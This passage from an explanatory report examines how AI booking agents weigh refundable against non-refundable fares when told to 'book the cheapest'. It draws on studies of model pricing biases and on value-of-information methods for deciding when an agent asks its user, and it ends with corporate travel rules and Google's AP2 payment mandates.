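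The prompt did not mention a chance of cancelling, and a model may favour "refundable" simply because it sounds like a benefit, so these implied chances are not the models' beliefs. They also depend on the price of the room, because in the logit model a refund adds the same dollar amount to the value of any room. Gemini's HK$439 implies a 22% chance of cancelling for a HK$1,600 room and 12% for a HK$3,200 one.

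Still, the conversion helps show whether the amounts are reasonable. In the 2025 booking data, guests cancelled roughly 11% to 22% of hotel reservations, depending on where they booked. Gemini's 15% is within that range, GPT-4o's 23% is just above it, and Llama's 40% would suit only a user with very uncertain plans.

The guests' 5% may be too low a standard for an agent. Masiero, Heo and Pan interviewed people staying at the hotel, so their sample left out anyone who had cancelled. The 5% is also an average, and guests differed. The hotel charged HK$960 extra for a refundable room, and PolyU's *Hotel guests are willing to pay extra for the right features* reports that few guests were willing to pay that rate. A little under a quarter of those interviewed had booked a refundable room, and some of them may have had good reason to expect a change of plans.

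Paying HK$960 more for a refundable version of a HK$2,400 room saves money on average only if the chance of cancelling is above 29%. At that premium, Gemini would almost always book the cheaper room and GPT-4o usually would, while Llama would usually pay for the refundable one. For a user with a 12% chance of cancelling, Llama's usual choice would cost an average of HK$557 a night more than the cheaper room.

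Most hotels charge less than this for flexibility. At the premiums Lacetera found, 10% to 15% of the refundable price, all three models would choose the refundable room more often than not. That would suit a user with a 20% chance of cancelling, but a user who is nearly certain to travel would be paying for flexibility they probably won't need.

### What a description of the user changes

An agent usually knows something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues repeated the test with two short user descriptions. One described a student on a leisure trip who wanted to travel the world as cheaply as possible. The other described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. A further version added three earlier examples in which the student had chosen the cheaper room.

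The table gives each model's willingness to pay for a refund, with the implied chance of cancelling a HK$2,400 room in brackets:

| What the model knew about the user | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HK$439 (15%) | HK$712 (23%) | HK$1,616 (40%) |
| Nothing, with the two rooms swapped | HK$403 (14%) | HK$747 (24%) | HK$1,234 (34%) |
| Budget student | always took the cheapest room | HK$370 (13%) | HK$414 (15%) |
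| Budget student with three cheap past choices | always took the cheapest room | HK$129 (5%) | HK$164 (6%) |
| Business traveller | HK$11,609 (83%) | HK$1,073 (31%) | HK$3,604 (60%) |

The student is the study's closest match to a user who says "book the cheapest". Gemini treated the student's description as an absolute rule to take the cheaper room. GPT-4o and Llama also took the cheaper room in more than 95% of choices, which makes their estimates less reliable. Some of their other estimates for the student imply a preference for a worse view or a lower floor.

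Always taking the lowest price works well for a student who is sure to travel. But suppose a student on a small budget has a 40% chance of cancelling and can book a room for $180 without a refund or $200 with one. The refundable room has an expected cost of $120, so an agent that behaved like Gemini would waste $60 on average. Reusens and colleagues likewise argue that flexible terms can lower a budget traveller's costs in the long run.

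For the business traveller, Gemini valued a refund at HK$11,609, more than three times the price of the most expensive room in the test. This shows that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, not that a refund was literally worth that much. The difference between human travellers was much smaller, with business travellers valuing a refund at HK$144 and leisure travellers at HK$115. Business trips may well be less certain than holidays, but the description said only that the company was generous, and a company that pays for comfort may still not want to pay for unused flexibility.

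When Reusens and colleagues added three past choices of the more expensive room to the business description, Gemini began to favour higher prices for their own sake. An agent that did this might book a refundable room because it was expensive, even if a cheaper room had the same refund terms.

Past choices had less predictable effects when the model had no description of the user. Three cheap choices generally lowered the amount models would pay for features, and three expensive ones generally raised it. But a single clear example of a cheap choice raised the amount GPT-4o would pay for a refund. So an agent's provider can't assume that adding a user's booking history to the prompt will move the agent's choice in the expected direction.

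### Listing order and wording

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in a list. In the first run with no user information, listing a room first made Llama more likely to choose it by about as much as a HK$960 price cut would. For Gemini, the effect was equivalent to a cut of about HK$100, which is enough to matter when a choice is close. If a refundable room costs HK$400 more than an otherwise identical non-refundable one, Gemini's weights imply that it would choose the refundable room 97% of the time when that room comes first and 18% when it comes second. GPT-4o had no clear preference for either position in that run, but leaned towards the second room when the researchers swapped the order.

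Travel sites that sort by price put the non-refundable rate first, so this bias toward the first offer listed would often favour the cheap booking. A hotel that wanted agents to book flexible rates more often could list those first instead. An agent can protect its user by comparing the offers in both orders and looking more closely if its choice changes.

The wording of an offer also affects how much models will pay. Reusens and colleagues added two sentences about boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view. Gemini's willingness to pay for the view almost doubled, and the other two models' more than quadrupled. Cutting the description of the club roughly halved what all three would pay for it. The researchers didn't vary the wording of refund terms, but a paragraph about the freedom to change plans might have a similar effect. Wording would influence an agent less if it first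 reduced every offer to the same few facts, such as the price, the refund deadline, the cancellation fee and any credit.

The three models also differed in consistency. When Reusens and colleagues reworded the room descriptions, Gemini's amounts changed little and Llama's varied most. The main results exclude four smaller models because those models tended to pick the first room, choose almost unpredictably or prefer higher prices.

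### Differences across 28 models

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) is a larger test, covering 28 models from eight providers. It has 3,600 tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York City. Half the tasks offer two hotels and half offer three. Each model did every task twice, with the hotels in a different order the second time. The prompt was to book a hotel for one night, and it included no information about the user.

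Every hotel's description stated whether cancellation was free. Kireyev assigned that feature at random each time a hotel appeared, along with a price from the hotel's usual range. This separates the effect of free cancellation from the quality of the hotels that offer it.

Five small models usually chose the first hotel, whatever it offered. Llama 3.2 1B did so every time, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which did so least often, still chose it 88% of the time. An agent running on one of these models would book a refundable room mainly when one happened to come first.

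The other 23 models responded to the options, but in different ways. On the two-hotel tasks, the average price of the rooms they booked ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. Knowing a model's provider doesn't help much in predicting its choices. For example, at a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one extra point on a ten-point review score, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222 and the smallest version, Nano, would pay $500.

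A more expensive booking isn't necessarily more flexible. In one task, a three-star hotel cost $148 and a four-star hotel cost $281, and both offered free cancellation. Five models, including GPT-5.4, chose the three-star hotel, while three others, including Phi-4 Mini, paid $133 more for the four-star hotel.

Kireyev reports each model's weight on free cancellation as a raw coefficient, not in dollars. A model that chooses more consistently has larger weights on every feature, so the raw weights can't be compared directly between models. Comparisons within one model are safer. For the most price-sensitive models, review scores and stars mattered most. For several models in the middle of the range, free cancellation could count for about as much as an extra star or review point. Most models would pay over $200 for a review point on a $250 room. If they valued free cancellation anywhere near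 that highly, they would overpay for it on most trips.

Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce such overpayment. Kireyev tried this with five models, and all five became less willing to pay for a better review score. The amount Phi-4 Mini would pay fell from $1,020 to $147. Reusens and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, so the amounts they measured might also fall if models could first work through the user's likely plans. Neither study tested whether reasoning changes how much a model values a refund.

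### Tests closer to "book the cheapest"

Instructions about money don't always make a model choose cheaper options. Kireyev told six models to book for a value-conscious client, and all six would then pay more for a better review score. The amount Gemma 2 9B would pay rose from $70 to $215. The models may have interpreted "value" as quality for the price. "Cheapest" is clearer about price, but it doesn't specify whether to count the cost of cancelling.

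*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested how an instruction affects a model's caution about non-refundable rooms. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, acted as shopping agents that could buy, ask the user or decline. Each model saw one room at a time, and the researchers changed the same room's terms from free cancellation to non-refundable.

The models held back from buying a non-refundable room 81% of the time under the most cautious instruction, which was to buy only if confident and to ask if in any doubt. That fell to 10% under the most permissive instruction, which was to buy the best match without checking.

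Some of that caution applied even when a refund was available. In a version of the test with clothes, models given the cautious instruction held back from 92% of purchases that the user couldn't return and about two-thirds of those that the user could. Under the permissive instruction, they held back from 17% and 3%. Models were therefore more cautious when the user couldn't get a refund, but the wording of the instruction had a much larger effect.

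The models almost never bought an item that cost 20% more than the user's stated limit. Below the limit, price made little difference unless the instruction was cautious.

Most published tests of flight booking do not measure how an agent chooses between refundable and non-refundable fares. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), part of a widely used series of tests for customer-service agents, the agent works for the airline. It must get the user's explicit agreement before it changes a booking, refuse requests that break the airline's policy and avoid subjective recommendations. Advising a user to pay for a refundable fare could break those instructions. In a task from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a user tries to cancel an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. The user has already bought the wrong ticket for their plans, and the agent passes by applying the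 airline's rule.

Models can fail to find the cheapest flight even when a task asks for it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a user who wants the cheapest economy route from Atlanta to Philadelphia. A run with Kimi K3 kept the user's existing connection through Chicago and priced it at $216. A run with the paper's own system, Caddie, compared the available routes and found one through New York for $207. This is only one example, but an agent that misses the lowest fare will also use the wrong figure to calculate the flexibility premium.

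Scoring rules can discourage an agent from leaving the decision to the user. In a task from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a traveller wanted the cheapest flight and hotel in Florence that met their preferences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna named a hotel and a flight but didn't formally record either as its choice, so it earned no credit. If developers trained agents on such a score, the agents might learn to commit to a booking before the user had seen the refund terms.

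*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) includes a user who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight to get it, which is close to the conference user's instruction. But the flights differ in features such as travel time and airline, not in refund terms.

None of these tests offers an agent the same flight at a refundable and a non-refundable fare and tells it to book the cheapest. A researcher could easily build such a test from the conference example by offering the $300 and $390 seats with no travel credit, stating that the trip would be worthless if the user cancelled, and varying the stated chance of cancelling from 1% to 60%. An agent that minimised the user's average cost would switch to the refundable seat at about 23%, while one that took "cheapest" to mean the lowest price today would book the $300 seat every time.

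## When the agent should ask the user

At a 23% chance of cancellation, switching from the $300 seat to the $390 one makes sense only if "cheapest" means the lowest cost on average. The user may have meant something else, and probably knows more than the agent about whether the trip will go ahead. Asking could settle either point, but it takes the user's time and may delay the booking.

### What "cheapest" authorises

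"Book the cheapest flight" could reasonably mean at least three things: the lowest stated price, the lowest expected cost, or the cheapest fare the user would accept.

The best argument for booking the lowest stated price is that it's predictable. The user knows what the agent will do and can check afterwards by comparing prices. They can't easily check a claim that the $390 seat was cheaper on average, because that depends on the agent's estimate of how likely their plans are to change. Such estimates may be poor, since the models that Reusens and colleagues tested disagreed widely about the value of a refund. A provider that earned commission on expensive fares could also use a high estimate to justify selling them.

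Users may also object if the agent spends more than they asked. If it pays $390 instead of $300 and the trip goes ahead, the user is $90 worse off because the agent departed from the instruction. Many users would probably find that harder to forgive than the larger loss from cancelling a $300 booking, because that risk came with the kind of ticket they requested.

The case for choosing the lowest expected cost is that people who ask for the cheapest flight usually want to save money, and the ticket price is only part of what a trip may cost them. A good human assistant who knew that the organisers hadn't yet accepted the user's talk would hesitate to buy a nonrefundable ticket. If the user has a 50% chance of cancelling, the nonrefundable $300 seat still costs $300, while the refundable one costs $195 on average.

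On the third reading, the request includes conditions that the user didn't state. Few users would accept a flight that lands after their conference ends, however cheap it is, so the agent already has to apply some unstated conditions. Someone who would never knowingly risk $300 on an uncertain trip may likewise assume the ticket is refundable.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,568 requests from people playing a flight-booking game. One player described the flight they wanted, based on a set of preferences, and the other had to pick it. Some requests combined several wishes, such as a particular airline, the lowest price and fewer stops. Even players who tried to describe all their preferences left it unclear how much of one thing they would give up for another. The third reading is therefore probably closest to how people talk, but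 it leaves the agent the most room for error, since it could defend almost any fare as the cheapest acceptable one.

For a user with firm plans, all three readings normally lead to the $300 seat. They lead to different choices when the user might well cancel, and asking is then usually much less trouble than a wrong guess. As a reasonable compromise, the agent can use expected cost to decide when to ask, and pay more than the lowest suitable price only with permission. The main exception is when the user can't be reached.

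### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns an answer before it acts. The agent should ask when this improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user's plans are firm, with a 5% chance of cancelling, and a 30% chance that they are unsettled, with a 50% chance of cancelling. The $300 seat leaves no credit, and the trip is worth nothing if the user cancels. The overall chance of cancelling is 18.5%, which is below the break-even of 23%, so an agent that doesn't ask should book the $300 seat. A truthful answer would let it choose separately for each case:

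| User's plans | Chance | Cost of the non-refundable seat | Average cost of the refundable seat | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.7 | $300 | $370.50 | non-refundable |
| Unsettled | 0.3 | $300 | $195 | refundable |

If the agent asks, the expected cost is 70% of $300 plus 30% of $195, or $268.50, so asking lowers the expected cost by $31.50. All of that saving comes from users with unsettled plans, because the agent books everyone else the same seat as it would have without asking.

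If the refundable seat cost $900, even a user with unsettled plans would pay $450 on average for it. The agent would book the $300 seat whatever the user said, so asking would save nothing. If the two fares were $40 and $52, the break-even probability would still be 23%, but asking would save only $4.20.

The table shows how the value of the answer changes with the refundable fare when the cheap seat costs $300:

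| Refundable fare | What the agent should book without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $310 | refundable | $0 |
| $330 | refundable | $9.45 |
| $368 | either | about $35 |
| $390 | non-refundable | $31.50 |
| $450 | non-refundable | $22.50 |
| $900 | non-refundable | $0 |

The user's answer is most useful when the agent is close to undecided. At $310, flexibility costs so little that even a user with firm plans should take it.

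For the hotel room at $180 nonrefundable or $200 refundable, the same user's 18.5% chance of cancelling is above the 10% break-even, so an agent that minimizes expected cost would book the refundable rate without asking. If it asked and learned that the user's plans were firm, it would book the nonrefundable rate instead and save $10 on average. Averaged over the possible answers, the question is worth $7.

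The burden of asking is harder to estimate. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour and needs a minute to reply loses 50 cents' worth of time, but the interruption may bother them more than that. Asking is least disruptive when the user has to look at the booking anyway. OpenAI's Dots already require the user to confirm each purchase, so a Dot could add the question to that screen with almost no extra interruption.

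People seem to decide in roughly the same way. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice between acting and asking through expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. This equals the value of a perfect answer. An agent that buys the $300 seat has no regret if the user's plans are firm and $105 of regret if they are unsettled. With a 30% chance that they are unsettled, the expected regret is again $31.50.

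In the first of two experiments, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there were. Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they were unsure, especially if the list of drinks was long. In the second, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. A mistake would have been minor in some cases, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and serious in others, such as breaking down the wrong door.

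Participants were more likely to ask when they were uncertain and when mistakes were costly, but uncertainty had the larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, a little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and further uncertainty added nothing. A costly mistake raised it by only about 4 points. An agent that copied this behaviour might ask about nearly every doubt, including one over a $40 ticket.

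### Agents that calculate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for language models. The model first estimates how likely each possible user preference is. It then writes several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question, it predicts the possible replies, updates its estimates as if it had received each one, and works out how good its best action would then be. The value of a question is

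Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where b stands for the agent's present beliefs, V(b) is the expected result of the best action under those beliefs, p(y) is the chance of reply y, and b_y stands for the beliefs after that reply. In the conference example, V(b) is a cost of $300 and the sum is a cost of $268.50. If the most valuable question is worth more than it costs, the agent asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

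Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a choice of flights. In the flight task, the agent saw which of three flights a user had picked in each of five earlier rounds. It then had to predict which of three new flights the user would pick, and could ask about the user's preferences first.

Refundability was not one of the flight features. The task uses data from Lin and colleagues' game. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which draws on the same data, lists all eight features: four airlines, price, number of stops, longest stop and arrival time before a meeting. A related flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also leaves out refundability. The results therefore show whether an agent can learn a user's tastes efficiently, but not whether it would ask about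 cancelling.

The comparison agents followed simpler policies. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one asked when the model judged it necessary, and one kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several question counts and thresholds, and their own procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

These are the flight results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when each question cost 0.01 points:

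| Policy | Questions per choice | Reward | Reward after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask when the model judges it necessary | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best confidence threshold | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Value of information | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The procedure did as well as the agent that always asked four questions, while asking fewer than half as many. It also adjusted to the stakes. In one pair of examples, it stopped at 55% confidence when guessing an animal for one point, but on a diagnosis worth ten points, it kept asking questions after the other agent had reached 90% confidence and settled on the wrong illness. A booking agent should likewise treat the $40 and $300 tickets differently because the stakes differ.

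The procedure depends on the model's own estimates, which can be wrong in either direction. In the guessing game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the procedure scored −0.96 when the deduction per question was largest, while an agent that never asked scored 0. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked too little when each question deducted 0.05 points. It scored 0.25, but would have scored 0.28 if it had asked as often as it did when the deduction was smaller.

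*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the fields an agent fills in when it uses a software tool, such as the date, route and fare type for a flight-booking tool. The agent works out how much each question would raise its chance of filling in the fields correctly, and subtracts a penalty if it has already asked about the same field. On ambiguous requests in several areas, including travel booking, its rate of correct tool calls was 7% to 39% higher than those of other methods, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions.

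The agent still asked unnecessary questions. Suri and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, it averaged about one question even on requests that already contained all the information it needed.

A booking agent would also have to account for the money at stake, because this measure treats a wrong fare type as the same error at any price. If the right fare depends on whether the user's plans are firm, their answer raises the chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 100% for both the $40 ticket and the $300 one.

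Rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty can also reward questions that don't affect the booking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports that this kind of training improved task success with very few extra interactions. But asking about the user's plans reduces uncertainty even when the refundable seat is so expensive, at $900, that no answer could change the booking.

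### Users that an average overlooks

A provider that asks only when the average benefit is high enough may fail a minority of its users. Suppose 97% of users have firm plans and 3% have unsettled ones, with the same chances of cancelling as before. Asking is worth an average of 3% of $105, or $3.15, per user. If asking costs $4, the provider does best on average by never asking, but each user with unsettled plans loses an average of $105.

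*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simple model of this problem. An assistant has to guess a user's preferences on several points, and each question counts against it as much as one wrong guess. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though anyone may differ from their group on some points. If users often differ from their group, an answer on one point is little help in guessing the others, and the assistant should ask nothing. If one group is much larger, the assistant may also do best on average by asking nothing and treating everyone as a member of that group, but the smaller group then gets poor results.

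Park and colleagues also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. Asking about four kinds gave the best average result. As the researchers gave more weight to the people the system served worst, the best number rose to nine and then ten. In their theoretical model, however, extreme concern for the worst-off could reduce the best number to zero, so fairness doesn't always require more questions.

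A booking agent can ask only the users whose calendar entry or request suggests that the trip is uncertain. If a tentative meeting raises the chance of unsettled plans from 3% to 30%, the question is worth $31.50 for that user.

### How to word the question

The agent could ask, "Would you like a flexible ticket?", but most people would want one if the question leaves out the price. If every user said yes and the agent bought them all refundable seats, the average cost would be $317.85, which is $17.85 more than if it had never asked. Some users might instead say no because they remember asking for the cheapest flight, even if they are still waiting for news about their talk.

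A better version is: "The cheapest seat is $300, and you'd get nothing back if you cancelled. A refundable seat is $90 more, which is worth it if there's at least a one-in-four chance that you'll cancel. Is anything still undecided that could stop the trip?"

This message gives the user the premium, the amount they could lose and the break-even chance. Mentioning only the possible $300 loss might push users towards the refundable seat, and mentioning only the extra $90 might push them away from it. The break-even chance saves them the arithmetic, but it has to reflect the actual fare conditions. If the cheap seat leaves a credit worth $200 to this user, the message should mention the credit and give the break-even chance as about one in two.

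In the last sentence, the agent asks for a fact because people tend to overestimate small risks and overpay for options. A user who says that the organisers will announce their decision next Friday gives the agent a date to compare with the refund deadline. If the user picks one of the seats instead, the agent should book it, even if its calculation favours the other.

Buttons such as "Plans are firm", "Still waiting for news" and "Just book the cheapest" would make the question quicker to answer. The third button lets the user insist on the lowest stated price without explaining why.

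Some answers remain useful after the trip. If a user says they always want the lowest price, refundable or not, the agent can record that as a rule and apply it whenever the user asks for the "cheapest" option. Such an answer can be worth much more than $31.50.

### Delay, unreliable answers and too many questions

The agent should normally search first and ask just before it pays. The search shows how much more the refundable fare costs and whether the cheap fare leaves a credit if the user cancels, and the agent needs both facts to judge whether a question is worthwhile. If it waits until after it has paid, the answer may come too late.

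*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer can lose its value. The researchers removed information from office, coding and tool-use tasks and gave it back to the agent at different stages. In one set of tasks, agents with three attempts succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned a missing goal, and 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway. For a non-refundable booking, an answer probably loses its value more suddenly, when the user can no longer get the money back.

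Waiting for a reply can also cost the user money. If both fares rise by $10 before the reply comes, the user pays $8.50 more on average, which reduces the value of asking from $31.50 to $23. If the agent expects the fares to rise by more than about $37, it should book without waiting.

Unreliable answers reduce the value of asking faster. Suppose users describe their plans wrongly 20% of the time, whether or not they are likely to cancel, perhaps because they are busy or optimistic. The agent then buys the cheap seat for some people who are likely to cancel and the refundable one for some who aren't, and the value of asking falls to about $15. It falls to zero at an error rate of 39%, even though the answers are still somewhat more accurate than a coin toss.

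Asking too often can make answers less reliable. A user who has to approve the airline, the seat, the bag and the refund terms may start tapping the first button each time. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience the burden. A booking agent would be safer assuming that each extra question burdens the user more than the last. It should usually ask only the most valuable question, or combine two closely related ones in one message.

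Providers can't rely on models to ask at the right time without help. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have replaced all three, but more reasoning may not solve the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers. A provider could instead make the agent compare the refund terms and calculate the value of asking the user a question before every payment.

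### Booking first and asking afterwards

If the user can easily correct a mistake, the agent may not need to ask before it acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and then receiving a correction. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When that user could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. The other methods in the comparison didn't adapt in this way.

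For flights, the 24-hour rule can make it cheap to correct a booking. The agent books the $300 seat directly with the airline, then immediately asks the user whether their plans are firm. It keeps the ticket unless the user says their plans are unsettled, in which case it cancels within 24 hours and buys the refundable seat. If the user doesn't reply, they have the same ticket the agent would have bought without asking.

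This protects most users from a fare rise while the agent waits. If both fares go up by $10, only users with unsettled plans who end up travelling pay the increase, so the average cost is $1.50 instead of $8.50. The agent should check that the refundable seat is still available at a reasonable price before it cancels the first ticket. In this example, the switch is worthwhile if the refundable seat costs less than $600.

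The method fails in several common situations:

- The rule doesn't cover the booking, because the flight leaves in less than a week or the agent bought the ticket from an online agency.
- The user doesn't see the message in time. The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, so a booking late on Friday night may leave someone who ignores messages at weekends with no chance to object.
- The user has little room on their card. They may have to carry the charges for both tickets for several days while the airline processes the refund.
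- The airline doesn't let the agent cancel. The user then has to do it, and the message should explain how and by what time.

If the airline offers a free hold instead of a refund, the agent can hold the $300 fare while it asks, without charging the card. In either case, the agent should tell the user the deadline and what will happen if they don't reply. It should not use this method if the user asked it only to find a flight, because being able to cancel a purchase doesn't give the agent permission to make it.

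A hotel room with free cancellation works in a similar way. The agent can book the $200 room, ask about the user's plans, and switch to the $180 one if the plans are firm. The user has longer to answer, but the cheap rate may disappear before they do.

### If the user can't be reached

An agent that gets no reply should first consider how much it would lose by waiting. If the trip is months away and the fare seems stable, it can wait and ask again. If it has to act soon, it should use a free hold or the 24-hour rule where possible.

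When neither is available, the refundable seat can serve the same purpose. The agent books it for $390 and keeps trying to reach the user. If they reply that their plans are firm, the agent buys the $300 seat and cancels the refundable one. As long as the cheap fare is still $300 and cancelling is free, the expected cost is $268.50, the same as if the user had answered before the booking.

If the user never replies, they keep a refundable seat that costs $317.85 on average, $17.85 more than the cheap one. The method is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a reply in time is above about 36%. It is also less useful if the cheap fare is likely to rise. Even if the user is certain to reply in time, the method saves nothing once that fare reaches $345.

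This means spending $90 more than the lowest price without permission, at least for a few days. But a user who objects can get the whole $390 back, and may get nothing back for the $300 seat. The agent can reasonably do this if the price is within the user's spending limit and the agent has good reason to expect a reply or a change of plans. It shouldn't if the user has insisted on the lowest price or is short of money.

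Without such a reason, the agent should book the $300 seat, because that is the plainest reading of the request. It should immediately tell the user that the ticket can't be refunded and whether there is still time to change it.

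## Stating flexibility in advance: travel policies and payment mandates

An agent that can't reach its user has to guess how much extra they would pay for a refundable booking. The user can avoid this by giving the agent a rule before it starts to shop. Companies already give such rules to employees who book travel, and new payment systems can check some of these rules before a payment goes through.

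### Three forms of rule

The simplest rule is a yes-or-no requirement, such as "book only refundable fares". A price limit might be "pay up to $40 more for a cash refund". A conditional rule depends on a fact about the trip, as in "book a refundable fare unless the meeting is confirmed".

The table shows what an agent would book under each rule. The last flight has only one fare, which leaves the user with a travel credit if they cancel.

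| Offer | Refundable only | Up to $40 more for a cash refund | Refundable unless the meeting is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at $180, or $200 with a refund | $200 room | $200 room | $180 if confirmed, $200 if not |
| Flight at $300, or $390 with a refund | $390 seat | $300 seat | $300 if confirmed, $390 if not |
| Flight at $300, credit only | nothing | $300 seat | $300 if confirmed, nothing if not |

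Take the user from the previous section, whose plans have a 70% chance of being firm (5% chance of cancelling) and a 30% chance of being unsettled (50% chance). Suppose that the meeting is confirmed exactly when the plans are firm, and that the cheaper booking is worth nothing after a cancellation. The average costs are then:

| Rule | Room | Flight with two fares |
|---|---|---|
| Always the lowest price | $180 | $300 |
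| Refundable only | $163 | $317.85 |
| Up to $40 more for a cash refund | $163 | $300 |
| Refundable unless the meeting is confirmed | $156 | $268.50 |

The refundable-only rule saves money on the room but costs an extra $17.85 on the flight. On the credit-only flight, the rule stops the agent from buying anything, even if the user is certain to travel. An agent could get around this by counting the credit as a refund, but a user who wanted their money back would object.

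The price limit always produces a booking, but it doesn't account for how likely the user is to cancel. A user with unsettled plans gets the $300 seat, which costs them $105 more on average than the refundable one.

A fixed dollar limit also suits some prices better than others. Paying $40 more for a refund on a $300 fare makes sense if the chance of cancelling is at least 12%. On a $1,200 fare, a 3% chance is enough. A percentage limit avoids this problem. If N is the cheap fare, s is what it is still worth after a cancellation and p is the chance of cancelling, the most the user should add for a full refund is

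(N − s) × p / (1 − p)

If the cheap fare leaves no credit after cancellation, a user with a 5% chance of cancelling should pay at most about 5% more for a refundable one. The limit is about 14% for a 12% chance, 33% for a 25% chance, and 100% for a 50% chance. A credit lowers the limit. For example, with a $300 cheap fare and a 12% chance of cancelling, a credit worth $200 reduces the most the user should pay for refundability from $41 to $14.

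The conditional rule has the lowest average cost on both offers, but it doesn't limit the fare. If the refundable seat cost $900, the agent would still buy it whenever the meeting was unconfirmed, even though the cheap seat would cost less on average. The user also has to specify what counts as confirmation, such as an accepted calendar invitation.

A combined rule fixes most of these problems: "If the meeting is confirmed, book the cheapest fare. If it isn't, pay up to double that for a fare that's refundable in cash, and ask me if there isn't one." The user should also say what the agent should do if they don't reply.

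### Rules that organisations give their bookers

Some corporate booking tools include the yes-or-no rule as a setting. Travel Code's *What is the "Refundable rates only" restriction for hotels?* (2026) describes one that restricts employees to hotel rates that allow cancellation. Non-refundable rates "are flagged as violations (even if cheaper)".

That makes more sense for hotels than it would for flights. Suppose a company makes 1,000 bookings at the prices above and its employees cancel 12% of them. Refundable rooms would cost $176,000 and non-refundable ones $180,000. Refundable flights would cost $343,200 and non-refundable ones $300,000. A company can judge a rule by such totals because it spreads the risk over many trips, unlike someone who flies once a year.

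Many company policies tell employees to take the "lowest logical fare", which usually means the cheapest fare that meets the company's conditions, such as limits on departure times and connections. This rule limits how much inconvenience an employee must accept to save money, but doesn't by itself determine whether to pay more for a refundable ticket. An agent given this instruction also needs the company's conditions.

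The US government, which negotiates refundable contract fares for federal employees, has used a rule closer to the conditional one. For many years, the Federal Travel Regulation let employees buy a non-refundable fare outside those contracts only if they knew or reasonably expected that they would use the ticket and their agency judged the fare practical and cost-effective. A booking agent could apply the same test by making the refundable fare the default and asking for evidence that the trip is firm before it buys the cheaper one.

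### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A written instruction guides the agent, but the seller cannot check that the agent followed it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard Google announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digital records of what the agent may do. The user approves the mandate, and a cryptographic signature reveals any later change to it.

In AP2's first version, the mandate for a purchase made while the user was absent could include the products they wanted, an expiry time and "relevant purchase decision criteria like refundability". That version mainly supported purchases made with the user present, and its roadmap listed support for purchases in the user's absence under later versions.

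An example from the first version of AP2, for a pair of red shoes, sets the field "required_refundability" to "true". In Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the code of a software package for that version, the field is spelled "requires_refundability". According to a note in the code, the package silently ignores the example's spelling. A user could therefore sign a mandate that required a refund, and a seller using this package would never see the requirement.

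Even with the right spelling, "true" doesn't specify how much of the price the seller must return, by what date the user has to cancel, or whether a credit is good enough.

Google later released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. This version links a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, to a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. A mandate is open while it contains only the user's conditions, and closed once it refers to one particular purchase.

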